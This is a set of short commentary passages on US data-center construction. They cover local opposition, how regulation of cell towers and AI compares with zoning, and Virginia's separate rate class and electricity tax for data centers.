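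Salo, who runs an energy consultancy, argues for building data centers quickly because the United States could lose its lead in AI to China if towns will not allow them. She accepts that worries about bills, water and noise are legitimate and wants companies and governments to do more to win people over. Her fear is reasonable if opposition becomes the main limit on construction, but that does not seem to be the case for now.

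Neither lesson fits data centers very well. Light-touch regulation relies on general law, which includes the zoning rules that apply to data centers and other industrial sites alike. A special rule forcing counties to accept data centers would therefore depart from the approach Cruz admires and be closer to what Congress did for cell towers. Early regulation of AI models would not reduce the noise from a data center's cooling fans.

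Virginia's audit commission found that data centers were paying their own way, but warned that unchecked growth could double the state's demand for electricity within a decade and raise other customers' bills. According to George Mason University (2026), the state has since put the largest users in a separate rate class and introduced a tax, effective July 2026, on the electricity that data centers use. Companies can't withdraw from a tax as they can from a pledge. If Virginians' bills stay level over the next few years but they still oppose new data centers, cost was not their main objection.
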